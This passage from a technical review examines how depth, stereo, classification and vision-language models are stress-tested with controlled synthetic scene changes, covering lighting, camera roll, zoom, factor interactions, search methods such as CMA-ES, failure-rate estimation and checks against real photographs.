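The main results give AbsRel without a unit. Apple's Depth Pro has the lowest average error, 1.24, which must be a percentage. A plain ratio of 1.24 would mean an average error of 124%, but according to the appendix, 88.55% of Depth Pro's depths are within a factor of 1.25^0.125 (about 2.8%) of the truth. An error of 1.24% is about 2.5 cm for an object 2 m away.

The printed instabilities also don't quite fit their definition, because the formula for σ gives a variance but the values look like standard deviations. From the most to the least accurate model, the share of pixels outside the 2.8% band rises by about 15 percentage points for each percentage point of AbsRel. The mean instability is 0.33 for AbsRel and 5.57 for the share of pixels outside the band, a ratio of about 17. For variances, the ratio should be closer to 15², or 225. The same reasoning suggests that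 the self-inconsistency values aren't squared either, so all the figures below can be read as percentages or percentage points.

### Which changes cause the most trouble

The main results leave out one of the 12 alterations, which puts an object against an unusual background, such as a chair underwater. The team tested it separately on three models. The table shows the other 11, from most to least stable. Errors and instabilities are averages over nine models, and self-inconsistencies over five.

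| Alteration | Object's true depth | Average error | Instability | Self-inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Same | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Object resizing | Same apart from scale | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Object translation | Changes | 1.75 | 0.26 | – |
| Object rotation | Changes | 1.74 | 0.31 | – |
| New material for the object | Same | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| Camera pan or tilt | Changes | 1.72 | 0.35 | – |
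| Occlusion | Changes | 1.97 | 0.35 | – |
| New materials for the whole scene | Same | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Bending or reshaping the object | Changes | 1.68 | 0.40 | – |
| Camera roll | Rotates | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Dolly zoom | Changes | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |

Some of these differences don't show up in average error alone. Average error is almost the same when the lighting changes as when materials change throughout the scene, but instability is twice as high when the materials change.

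Even lighting, one of the two most stable cases, noticeably changes the outputs. Under different lighting, Depth Pro has an average error of 1.10% and a self-inconsistency of 1.26%. Its outputs are typically further from its base output than from the truth, as with the fish in the example.

Camera roll is a surprising weakness because it only rotates the picture. In one underwater scene, Depth Pro was more accurate than a competing model, UniDepthV2, at small roll angles but less accurate at large ones. Depth Pro placed the middle of a fish closest to the camera when the head was closest.

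For the occlusion test, the team surrounded the object with a cage of bars that hid 10–40% of it. Depth Anything V2 got a chair's shape right when only a few bars were in front of it, but made the seat almost vertical when there were many.

The order of the rows depends partly on how large Nugent and colleagues made each change. They made only small alterations when these changed the true depth, so that the scene stayed comparable, but allowed drastic changes to lighting and materials. A wider range of rotations would probably have raised the instability for rotation. PDE also summarises all the settings of an alteration in one number, so it doesn't show at what angle or focal length a model starts to fail. Comparisons between models are safer than comparisons between alterations, because all nine models processed the same images.

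The order also depends on the alignment. Nugent and colleagues repeated the analysis for five models, fitting only the scale and not the offset. New materials throughout the scene then caused the most instability (1.77), followed by camera roll (1.64), while dolly zoom fell to 1.17. Lighting rose to 0.92, behind resizing and rotation. Roll and material changes are therefore hard under both kinds of alignment, but the results for dolly zoom and lighting depend more on which one is used.

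The material results don't show which property of a material matters, since a swap changes colour, pattern and shine together. Guessing the cause by looking at the failures can be unreliable. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that labels regions of large depth error with a likely cause, such as a reflection or a lack of texture. Five people labelled 300 of these regions without seeing the program's answers, and its labels matched their consensus only about as often as chance would predict. The reflection label seemed to track gaps in the depth sensor's readings more than shiny surfaces. Varying shine alone, with colour and pattern fixed, would directly test whether shine matters.

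### Choosing a model

The next table compares the models. The last two columns are for outputs aligned by scale only.

| Model | Average error | Instability | Self-inconsistency | Error, scale only | Instability, scale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.24 | 0.30 | 1.52 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 1.40 | 2.83 | 1.05 |
| MoGe | 1.46 | 0.31 | 1.40 | 2.60 | 0.90 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.69 | 0.29 | – | – | – |
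| Metric3D V2 | 1.70 | 0.29 | 1.72 | 3.34 | 1.10 |
| Depth Anything V1 | 1.88 | 0.32 | – | – | – |
| Marigold | 2.17 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| MiDaS | 2.25 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| ZoeDepth | 2.42 | 0.41 | 2.86 | – | – |

ZoeDepth's scale-only error is 5.47 and its instability 1.69, the worst of the five models tested that way.

Nugent and colleagues conclude that Depth Pro is the most accurate model but less robust than some others. The accuracy claim is well supported, because Depth Pro has the lowest average error on all three metrics in the appendix with both kinds of alignment. The evidence for the robustness claim is weaker. UniDepthV2 is more stable by only 0.03 percentage points, the tables include no margins of error, and Depth Pro is the most stable model on AbsRel when only the scale is fitted. UniDepthV2 is the most stable again if a tester instead counts pixels within 2.8% of the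 truth.

A small advantage in stability also matters less than a larger one in accuracy. An error two standard deviations above average would be 1.84% for Depth Pro and 1.94% for UniDepthV2, so Depth Pro is slightly better even on its bad images. Under camera roll, the two have almost the same average error (1.70% for Depth Pro and 1.71% for UniDepthV2), but Depth Pro has an instability of 0.50 and UniDepthV2 has one of 0.32. The same calculation then gives 2.70% for Depth Pro and 2.35% for UniDepthV2. UniDepthV2 might be the better choice for a drone or a hand-held camera that often tilts sideways.

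A model's results can also be stable because it misses what is unusual about a scene. When the team added a bump to a desk, Depth Pro's output included a bump of the wrong size, while UniDepthV2's desk was almost flat. A model that relies on the typical shape of a desk will give steady results as long as the desk is typical. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to include odd shapes in a test.

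Much of Depth Pro's lead comes from its accuracy near the outlines of objects. When the team ignored pixels near the edge of the main object, the errors of UniDepthV2 and MoGe came close to Depth Pro's. Ali and colleagues found something similar in real photographs of rooms. Most of the edge failures of the strongest of their eight models disappeared when they allowed edges to be off by two pixels. Depth Pro's lead matters more for grasping a thin chair leg than for judging the slope of a floor.

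The best models are also the largest. Among models that need less than a trillion operations per image, the Base version of Depth Anything V2 is the most accurate, but its error is 46% higher than Depth Pro's. Depth Anything V2 models are more stable than UniDepthV2 models of similar size, which could matter for a small robot.

These results should not be the basis for choosing a model for a car. Nugent and colleagues say that PDE covers few object categories and no urban or driving scenes, and that it tests one alteration at a time. The NeurIPS version of their paper has an appendix on combined variations.

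### Zooming into a photograph

Researchers have since run controlled tests on real photographs, some of them with newer models. One of the simplest uses digital zoom. If a tester crops the middle of a photograph and enlarges it to the original size, the result has the geometry of a picture taken with a longer lens from the same spot. The distances are unchanged, and the focal length is larger by the zoom factor s. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, did this with 800 photographs of streets, rooms and other places and described each model's response by an exponent α:

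depth after zoom / depth before zoom ≈ s^(−α)

α is 0 for a correct model and 1 for a model that estimates distance only from how large things look, because such a model halves its estimate when an object looks twice as large.

| Model | Focal length | α |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (small) | Not used | 0.95 |
| ZoeDepth | Not used | 0.61 |
| MoGe-2 (small) | Estimated from the image | 0.36 |
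| UniDepthV2 (small) | Estimated from the image | 0.34 |
| Depth Pro | Estimated from the image | 0.31 |
| Metric3D v2 (small) | Supplied, correct | −0.07 |
| Metric3D v2 (small) | Supplied, not updated after the zoom | 0.93 |

At a zoom of 3, a model with an α of 0.95 places an object at about 10.6 m instead of 30 m. A larger network doesn't solve the problem. The biggest model in the study, a version of Depth Anything 3 with 1.69 billion parameters, had an α of about 0.5.

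The geometry explains why the task is hard. A point with sideways position X and depth Z appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image. With the longer focal length sf, this becomes

sfX/Z = fX/(Z/s)

which is where the point would appear in an ordinary photograph if its depth were Z/s. A zoomed photograph is therefore identical to an ordinary one of a scene squashed towards the camera. At a zoom of 2, a car 4.5 m long looks exactly like a car of normal width and height that is half as far away and only 2.25 m long. A model can tell them apart only if it has learned how long cars are or how quickly parallel lines usually converge. For a flat wall facing the camera, even that doesn't help.

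A zoomed image also loses detail, so Noor and Arifin blurred some photographs by the same amount without zooming. The typical depth changed by at most 4.1%, which rules out blur as the main cause. When they gave Depth Pro the true focal length, its α fell to −0.03, so the failure came from its estimate of the focal length. On ordinary photographs, however, using the true focal length raised the typical error in overall scale from about 15% to 21%, which suggests that the rest of the network partly compensates for errors in the focal-length estimate.

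PDE would miss most of this failure. At a zoom of 3, the small Depth Anything V2 shrinks all depths to roughly a third, but a typical point is only about 7% away from where a uniform shrinkage would put it. Aligning the output with the ground truth would remove the shrinkage and leave only the 7% deviation. A tester who cares about distances in metres needs a test without alignment, such as this one.

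The study also shows that self-consistency is a poor predictor of accuracy. Models with a larger α lost more accuracy when Noor and Arifin zoomed in (a rank correlation of 0.67, with a wide interval of 0.08 to 0.97). But α had almost no correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs (−0.09).

Training a model to be self-consistent can make it less accurate. Noor and Arifin trained the small Depth Anything V2 to give the same depths before and after a zoom, and its α on KITTI fell from 1.03 to 0.18. But the model had learned to treat blur as a sign of zoom, and blurring an ordinary photograph now changed its depths by 29.6%. Further training with blurred photographs reduced that change to 4.9% and α to 0.05, but the model's average error on ordinary KITTI images was then 17.5%, up from 13.8% in the original model.

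Noor and Arifin disclose that AI agents wrote and ran the experiments with limited direction, though the two researchers say they checked the results. Their code is public, and the test needs only a crop and a resize, so it would be easy to repeat.

Apple's newer model estimates focal length more accurately than the original Depth Pro. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model's estimate is within 25% of the true value for 88.6% of images, against 71.7% for the original. This might reduce the zoom error, but only if the estimate also grows in proportion to the zoom, and accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show whether it does.

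Hu and colleagues also measured how much depth jitters from one video frame to the next. Models that process each frame separately produced the sharpest outlines but unstable distances, while models that process many frames together were steadier but blurrier. Depth Pro 2, which can process several frames at full resolution, did better than both groups in the team's own tests. For a moving robot, jitter may be more relevant than PDE's instability, because it reflects the changes that occur in normal use.

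### Tilted cameras, harsh light and painted roads

Tests on real images support PDE's result for camera roll. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) tests models on five existing datasets, with images level or rolled by up to 15, 45 or 90 degrees. Performance falls substantially as the angle grows, for both transformers and models based on image generators. The paper attributes this to training on photographs that are nearly always level. *Sphere-Depth* (2026) comes closer to a proper sweep by tilting and rolling 360-degree images from −40 to +40 degrees in steps of 10, but its curves come from a single image.

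PDE's encouraging result for lighting may not hold in harsher conditions. *LuMon* (2026) tests depth models on images of lunar terrain. On one of its image sets, Depth Pro, MoGe-2, UniDepthV2 and Depth Anything 3 all have average errors between 51% and 55%. The paper concludes that the stark light near the Moon's poles disrupts the sense of scale that models learn from images taken on Earth. The terrain is unfamiliar as well as the light, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of lighting. It is still compatible with PDE's result, because PDE's alignment would hide an error in scale.

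A depth map can also have a low AbsRel when its surfaces are badly shaped. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) distorts true depth maps in controlled ways and compares the resulting scores. Depth maps with bumpy surfaces get a much lower AbsRel than those with good shapes but slightly wrong scale or orientation, even after alignment. PDE's main results use AbsRel, so a model could predict a wavy table top with little effect on its score.

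In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) measure such false bumps directly. They collected 468 photographs of street art and other pictures that give a strong illusion of depth, such as a hole painted on a pavement. The real surface is known to be flat or gently curved, so they could score a model without measuring any distances. One score rises with the amount of sharp bending in the predicted surface. It was about 861 for the illusions and 54 for matching images with the illusion edited out.

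They also cropped each photograph in four ways to remove some of the surroundings, and compared the bending in the full and cropped versions. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted that a painted road was flat when the whole street was visible, but predicted obstacles on it when the crop left little except the painting. All six models the team tried on such images produced false shapes. A car using such a model could brake for a painting as it fills more of the view.

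## Varying several factors and searching for failures

The sweeps described so far change one hazard factor and leave the others at a single setting, usually an easy one. So they miss failures that only occur when two or more hazards coincide. Testing combinations takes far more renderings, so testers either spread a limited number of renderings across the possible combinations or use an algorithm to search for those that make the model fail.

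### Two harmless hazards that fail together

Suppose a stereo model can match a kerb as long as the kerb keeps at least 20% of its daytime contrast. Darkness leaves 33% of the contrast and heavy rain leaves 50%, so the model passes both tests. If the two effects multiply, rain in the dark leaves about 17%, and the model fails. A tester who varied darkness and rain separately, starting from a dry daytime scene, would miss this failure because the model's performance would barely change in either test.

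The size of such an interaction is

I = E(dark, rain) − E(dark) − E(rain) + E(0)

If the bad-pixel rate is 2% in the base scene, 3% in the dark and 4% in the rain, adding the separate increases to the base rate predicts 5% for darkness and rain together. If the true rate is 40%, the interaction is 35 percentage points. The interaction can also be negative. Darkness might hide the misleading reflection in a shiny screen, or the first hazard might corrupt so many pixels that the second can add few more.

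In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) found a similar failure in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They rendered a virtual orange at different sizes in front of different backgrounds. The classifier was usually very accurate when the orange was twice its normal size, but it failed at that size in front of one sunlit mountain landscape, a failure that averaging over backgrounds would have hidden.

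### The cost of testing combinations

If a scene has nine factors with ten levels each, changing one factor at a time requires the base scene plus nine other levels of each factor, or 1 + 9 × 9 = 82 renderings. The full grid has 10⁹ combinations, which would take more than a year to render even at UnrealStereo's 30 frames per second.

| Design | Renderings | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 82 | Each factor, with the others at their base setting |
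| All pairs of factors | 2,998 | Each pair, with the other seven at their base setting |
| Latin hypercube | A few thousand, chosen by the tester | All nine factors together, thinly |
| Full grid | 1,000,000,000 | Every combination of the ten levels |

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a fixed number of renderings over all the factors at once. For 5,000 renderings, it works like this:

1. Divide the range of each factor into 5,000 equal slices.
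2. Pick one random value from each slice.
3. Shuffle each factor's list of values separately.
4. Use the first value on every list for the first rendering, the second value on every list for the second, and so on.

Each factor then takes 5,000 different values, spread evenly over its range. A grid of 5,000 points could not give each of the nine factors three levels, because that would take 3⁹ = 19,683 points.

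Sampling each factor evenly doesn't guarantee that the sample includes every important combination. With five renderings, darkness levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 might be paired with rain levels 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, which leaves out the heaviest rain in the deepest darkness. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a failure occurs only when two factors are both in the worst tenth of their ranges, it covers 1% of the possible settings, and about 50 of 5,000 renderings should show it. If it requires four factors to be in their worst tenth, the expected number is 0.5, so the sample would miss it more often than not.

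The tester also can no longer simply compare each rendering with a base scene. Every factor changes between renderings, so the tester needs a statistical model to separate their effects.

### Nine factors and twenty classifiers

Galella and colleagues built MAPS, the collection of virtual objects described earlier, for this kind of test. Their May 2026 study offers 2,618 objects from 560 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photo collection on which many classifiers train. The nine factors are the camera's direction around the object, elevation, distance and roll; the light's direction, elevation and power; and the background's hue and saturation.

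The team sorted the classes into 20 groups of related things and took the most typical class from each group along with its four nearest neighbours, for a total of 100 classes. They rendered every validated object in these classes 5,000 times, using Latin hypercube sampling, and ran 20 classifiers on the images, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to more recent transformers.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If z_c is the score of the correct class c, the decision margin is

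y = z_c − (the highest score of any other class)

If a classifier scores an image of a football 12 for "soccer ball" and 9 for "golf ball", the next-best class, the margin is 3. If the camera moves back and the scores become 7 and 8, the margin is −1 and the classifier is wrong. Unlike a count of right and wrong answers, the margin also shows how close a right answer came to being wrong. It stays the same when all the scores rise or fall by the same amount.

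Galella and colleagues then fitted two regressions for each object and classifier. The linear one treats the margin as a weighted sum of the factors x_j:

y = Σ β_j x_j + error

The polynomial one adds curvature and interactions:

y = Σ β_j x_j + Σ γ_j x_j² + Σ δ_jk x_j x_k + error

The last sum runs over pairs of factors. In the kerb example, the coefficient δ for darkness and rain would be negative. Before fitting, the team rescaled the factors and the margin to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of −0.4 for distance therefore means that moving the camera back by one standard deviation lowers the margin by 0.4 standard deviations. Circular factors, such as roll, enter the regression as a sine and a cosine, so that 359° and 1° are treated as close together.

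Camera distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear regressions, and the margin consistently fell as the camera moved away. Roll, elevation and background saturation also had considerable effects, while the three lighting factors mattered less. In the polynomial regressions, the effect of elevation was strongly curved, and the margin fell disproportionately in views from far above or below. Distance and elevation were among the top three factors for all 20 classifiers, regardless of their ImageNet accuracy. Galella and colleagues suspect that such views are rare in ImageNet's photographs. Camera changes were also among the hardest alterations for the depth models in PDE.

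Two equally accurate models can have different weaknesses. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both get about 69.8% of ImageNet's validation images right and do about equally well on the MAPS images, but they differ markedly in their sensitivity to the background's saturation and the power of the light.

The study is less informative about interactions between factors. Its summary adds up the absolute values of each factor's interaction terms, so the total doesn't show which other factors it combines badly with. Random noise also inflates the total, because errors of opposite sign don't cancel. A smooth product of two factors can only roughly approximate a sudden failure like the one with the kerb.

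### Why the ranking depends on the range

As with the alterations in PDE, the ranking depends on the range the testers chose for each factor. In MAPS, the camera distance runs from 1 to 8, so the same object covers roughly 1/64 as many pixels at distance 8 as at distance 1. The light's power runs only from 0.1 to 1.

Suppose a classifier's margin falls by 1 for each unit of distance and rises by 2 for each unit of light power. The standard deviation of an evenly spread factor is its range divided by √12, which is 2.02 for distance and 0.26 for power. One standard deviation of distance then changes the margin by 2.02, and one of power changes it by 0.52, so distance looks about four times as important. If the tester had varied distance only between 1 and 2, its effect on the same classifier would have been 0.29, and light power would have looked more important.

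It is therefore safer to conclude that distance matters most over the ranges in MAPS than that it matters most in general. The relevant viewpoints depend on the application, since a drone often sees a chair from directly above and a floor-cleaning robot never does. Comparisons between classifiers are again safer than comparisons between factors. Galella and colleagues say that MAPS isn't meant to measure robustness in actual use.

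### Weather, darkness and distance

Virtual streets allow similar tests for driving. *ProcSy* generates street scenes for testing segmentation networks, using a virtual copy of an area around Waterloo, Ontario, and repeats the same scenes with measured changes in weather and lighting. Khan describes the method in more detail in *Towards Synthetic Dataset Generation*. Khan tested DeepLab v3+, a widely used segmentation network, on bad weather that was missing from its training data, and used the results to work out which training images to collect.

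This design avoids the problem with comparing Cityscapes and ACDC, where the streets changed along with the weather. It could also measure interactions, since four versions of each street (dry or wet, by day or by night) are enough for the formula above.

The most detailed results on darkness and distance come from *SynDORBench*, a test of vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed one virtual person in a desert, in an open field or on a wharf, and rendered the scenes in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at midnight, from eight directions and four heights. They also processed the dark images to imitate a night-vision camera. The benchmark has 54,864 questions, some about whether a person is visible and others about what the person is doing.

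Yee and colleagues derived the three distances, 5.4, 10.8 and 23 m, from a surveillance standard that specifies how many pixels per metre a human observer needs to detect, observe, recognise or identify somebody. With their virtual camera, a person 1.7 m tall is about 319 pixels tall at 5.4 m and 74 at 23 m. Because the severity levels are based on pixels per metre, they are easier to apply to another camera than an arbitrary scale from 1 to 10 would be.

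They tested 16 open models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the conventional object detector YOLO11x. The table shows how often six of these correctly answered whether a person was visible.

| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 23 m | Night vision, 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95.1% | 53.5% | 62.8% | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 73.8% | 69.3% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
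| InternVL3-8B | 100.0% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 75.7% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.7% | 75.6% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 100.0% | 98.8% | 75.1% | 79.5% | 88.4% |

Going from 5.4 to 23 m lowers YOLO11x's accuracy by 42 percentage points by day but only 16 at night. The drop is smaller at night because the detector's accuracy was already low at 5.4 m.

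Gemma 3 4B shows the opposite pattern, which looks like the kerb example. Distance alone doesn't reduce its accuracy by day, but darkness alone reduces it by 7 points, and the two together reduce it by 24. However, the correct answers also change at night. If a person is in the image but too dark for a human to make out, the correct answer is "no". People labelled 2,000 images in this way, and a program trained on their labels, which was about 90% accurate in validation, labelled the rest. A model that nearly always answers "yes" would therefore lose accuracy as more people become too dark to see, even if its behaviour didn't change.

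A second metric, macro-F1, suggests this is part of the explanation. It gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, so a model can't get a high score by always giving the same answer. At night and at 23 m, Gemma 3 4B scores only 48.5%, while Gemma 3n E2B scores 79.1%. The daytime results don't include macro-F1, and the daytime pictures probably all contain a visible person, so a model that always said "yes" would look perfect.

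Yee and colleagues conclude that lighting and the number of pixels on the person matter more than model size. The table supports this, since the two small Gemma models do better than larger models in several columns. However, all the models tested have at most about 8 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

### Searching with CMA-ES

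In a fixed sample, most renderings turn out to show uninteresting settings. A search algorithm uses the results so far to decide what to render next, which requires a renderer that produces images on demand. A search of PUG:ImageNet, which covers 151 classes, can only choose among its finished images.

The algorithm that Galella and colleagues used to check that their objects were recognisable is called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It repeats four steps:

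1. Draw a small batch of settings from a bell-shaped cloud around the current best guess.
2. Render them and score each image, here by the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.
3. Move the centre of the cloud towards the settings with the best scores.
4. Stretch the cloud in directions that brought improvement and narrow it in others.

If the best views lie along a diagonal, for example because a closer camera must also be higher, the cloud becomes a diagonal ellipse. The algorithm uses only scores, so it works with Blender, which can't calculate how a small change in the scene would affect the classifier's output.

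The search usually succeeded quickly. With the transformer ViT-B/16 as the classifier, the median object needed seven batches. That is 42 images at the paper's stated batch size of six, or 70 at the batch size of ten given by the formula it cites. If a run got stuck, the team restarted it from another random point, up to ten times in total.

A search can find views that a large set of images misses. In the later analysis with 5,000 images per object, scarves were the only class that none of the 20 classifiers ever recognised. But every scarf in that analysis had passed the validation, so the search had already found a view in which at least one classifier recognised it. To search for failures instead, a tester would reverse the score, for example by minimising the decision margin or maximising the bad-pixel rate.

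### Strange poses

When failures are common, choosing settings at random is enough to find them. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the classifier Inception-v3 on 30 virtual objects, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. The classifier recognised 83% of ordinary views, but when the objects were given random positions and rotations, it recognised only 3.09% of views for the median object.

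They also started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one parameter at a time to a random value. The classifier failed in 81–83% of cases when they changed the pitch, roll or distance, in 69% when they turned the object around its vertical axis, and in 42% when they moved it sideways. The smallest rotation that caused a failure was typically 8–10°.

Lighting seemed to matter little. For the median object, accuracy under bright, medium and dark light differed by at most 2.29 percentage points. But overall accuracy was about 3%, which left little room for a larger difference, so this isn't good evidence that the classifier works well in poor light.

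Finding a particular mistake, such as a fire truck that the classifier labels as one specific wrong class, is harder. Alcorn and colleagues compared three methods, each with 100 iterations per attempt:

- Random search, concentrated on promising distances, produced the chosen wrong label in 78% of attempts.
- Finite differences succeeded in 92%. This method nudges each parameter slightly up and down, renders both versions, estimates the slope from the difference, and takes a step in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely.
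- A differentiable renderer, which calculates the slope directly, succeeded in only 32%. Its slopes were noisy and its images less realistic, and the team says its result isn't directly comparable with the other two.

The gap between the first two methods is less impressive than it looks, because finite differences use many more renderings. They need two for each of nine numbers (three for position and two for each angle), which makes 18 per step and 1,800 per attempt, while random search needs only one per iteration. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of renderings.

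Alcorn and colleagues also stress that the failures carry over to other models. AlexNet got 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence wrong. But it also got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so the poses that fooled Inception-v3 were barely harder for AlexNet than random ones. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector, is more interesting because that model was trained on different photographs. It failed on 75.5% of the poses, but showing that the failures carried over would also require its failure rate on random poses.

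Training on the failures helped only with the objects in the training set. After AlexNet trained on strange poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. Developers who use a stress test to improve a model therefore need to test it on new objects to check whether the problem is gone.

### From a failure to its cause

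A search finds settings where the model fails, but doesn't show why it fails there. 3DB, the tool behind the example of the orange, helps testers find the reason. The tester chooses which scene properties may change and supplies a search policy, which can be a simple grid or a more sophisticated algorithm. 3DB then renders the scenes in Blender and summarises the results by factor, object and visible part of the object.

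One of these summaries showed that ResNet-18 was worse at recognising a coffee mug when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee and suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. To test this, they wrote a setting that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and varied the mixture while keeping each viewpoint fixed. The predicted class stayed the same for all liquids in only 20.7% of viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and adding water made it more likely to predict "bucket".

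The final step, a sweep of one factor, took one person less than a day. Searching and sweeping work well together because researchers can use the search to decide where to look and the sweep to test an explanation.

### One failure, a region and a rate

A single failure proves that the system can fail and gives developers an image to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the failure would disappear if the camera moved by a centimetre.

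To find that out, a tester has to map the region of settings in which the system fails. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) does this for adversarial patches, printed patterns that mislead a vision model when stuck on an object. It rebuilds real scenes as 3D models, renders the patch from many distances and angles, and works out where the patch succeeds. The paper calls this region the patch's operational envelope. Patches that work from the view they were designed for often fail outside a narrow range around it. A tester could apply the same approach to a glass door by dividing distance and viewing angle into a grid, rendering several scenes in each cell, and reporting the share of failures per cell.

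Mapping a region this way takes many tests when there are more than a few factors. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) reduces the number of tests by fitting a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at untested settings. The method picks new settings to explore parts of the range where the surrogate is uncertain, to locate the boundary between success and failure more precisely, and to sample regions where failure is likely. It updates the surrogate after each test. The paper applies the method to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images. A surrogate can still miss a small failure region if none of the tests land near it.

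A failure rate is the share of cases in which the system fails under a stated mix of conditions. The share of failures among searched images can't be used as a failure rate, because the search deliberately seeks failures. If CMA-ES chooses the settings for 200 images and the system fails on 120 of them, the 60% mainly reflects how well the search worked.

Even when a sample is evenly spread, the accuracy measured on it applies only to that mix of settings. Inception-v3's 3% accuracy, for example, assumes that buses are upside down as often as upright. In 3DB, Leclerc and colleagues recreated rendered scenes with real objects and found that the classifier was either right in both versions or wrong in both 85% of the time. For each object, they had picked five scenes the classifier got right and five it got wrong, so the test measures how well the rendered and real results agree, not how often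 the classifier fails in the real room.

Importance sampling can correct for a deliberate focus on difficult conditions, provided that the tester knows how likely each setting was to be chosen. Let p(x) be the probability of setting x in actual use and q(x) its probability in the test. If F_i is 1 when rendering i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over N renderings is

(1/N) Σ F_i · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

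Suppose dark, rainy scenes make up 1% of actual driving but half of a 100-image test. The model fails on 40 of the 50 dark, rainy images and on one of the 50 ordinary ones, so the raw failure rate is 41%. Each dark, rainy failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the ordinary failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The corrected rate is (40 × 0.02 + 1.98)/100, or about 2.8%. Most of that comes from the single ordinary failure, so the estimate is very uncertain, and the tester should render more ordinary scenes before trusting it.

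*Bayesian Safety Validation* also uses importance sampling for its estimate, and uses the surrogate to choose where to sample. Results from a plain CMA-ES search are harder to correct because its sampling distribution keeps shifting and soon has almost no chance of reaching most settings, and weighting cannot account for failures in settings that were never sampled.

If 5,000 independent random renderings produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for that mix of settings is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A search that finds no failure gives no such limit, because it may have got stuck in a region without failures. Both the limit and the weights p(x) apply to a particular mix of conditions, and data from outside the renderer are needed to establish how often each condition occurs in use (its exposure).

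## Checking the findings against sparsely labelled real images

A model may fail on a rendered scene because of flaws in the rendering, so testers need to check their main findings on photographs. Zhang and colleagues used UnrealStereo to measure error at many severity levels, then checked the results on real images with hand-drawn masks. They argue that a small number of real images is enough, which limits the labelling work.

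Checking against sparsely labelled images works because a sweep produces specific predictions. The television sweep, for example, suggests that CoR will make fewer errors than MC-CNN on real shiny surfaces. Testing this prediction takes far fewer labelled photographs than searching for every weakness of both algorithms.

### Masks drawn on photographs

The annotators used Photoshop to trace masks on the training images of KITTI 2015 and Middlebury 2014. Zhang and colleagues shrank the Middlebury images to a quarter of their size before labelling and scoring them. If that means a quarter of the width and height, an error of 3 pixels corresponds to 12 in the original. They don't report how many people drew the masks or how closely their masks agreed.

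The masks record the type of hazard but not its severity, so a faintly patterned wall counts the same as a perfectly white one. Only the KITTI masks cover transparent regions.

Zhang and colleagues left out depth jumps because both datasets lack ground truth for many pixels. A program finds a jump by comparing the true disparities of neighbouring pixels, which it can't do if one of them has no value. Comparing pixels farther apart doesn't solve the problem, because disparity also changes across a slanted road. The sweep's results for bamboo and fences were therefore not checked against real images.

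### Five correlations

For each hazard, Zhang and colleagues compared the five algorithms' end-point errors (EPE) on rendered images with their errors inside the real masks. They summarised the agreement with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 if the plotted errors lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

The published correlations with KITTI are 0.55 for shine, 0.16 for lack of texture and 0.75 for transparency. With Middlebury, they are 0.76 for shine and 0.87 for lack of texture. The shine and texture correlations use the rendered results at high severity. Zhang and colleagues describe these figures as "a strong correlation" between synthetic and real performance.

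Elsewhere, the paper correlates each algorithm's error on the rendered hazards with its overall error, gets values of 0.25 to 0.63, and concludes that overall scores don't reflect performance on hazards. By that standard, the correlation of 0.55 between results on rendered and real shine isn't strong.

Each correlation also rests on only five points. The usual way to express the uncertainty is Fisher's method, which first converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped:

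z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of algorithms. For r = 0.55 and n = 5, z is 0.62 and its standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.77 to 2.00, which converts back to a correlation between −0.65 and 0.96. The method is only approximate for so few points, but the data are clearly compatible with both near-perfect agreement and a substantial negative relationship. Even if there were no relationship, five points would give a correlation of 0.55 or more about one time in six.

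The next table repeats the calculation for every comparison, using the error values reported in the paper. Two of the recomputed correlations differ from the published ones by 0.01, probably because of rounding. The last column uses the bad-pixel rate, for which the paper gives no correlations.

| Hazard and real dataset | Correlation (EPE) | 95% interval | Correlation (bad-pixel rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
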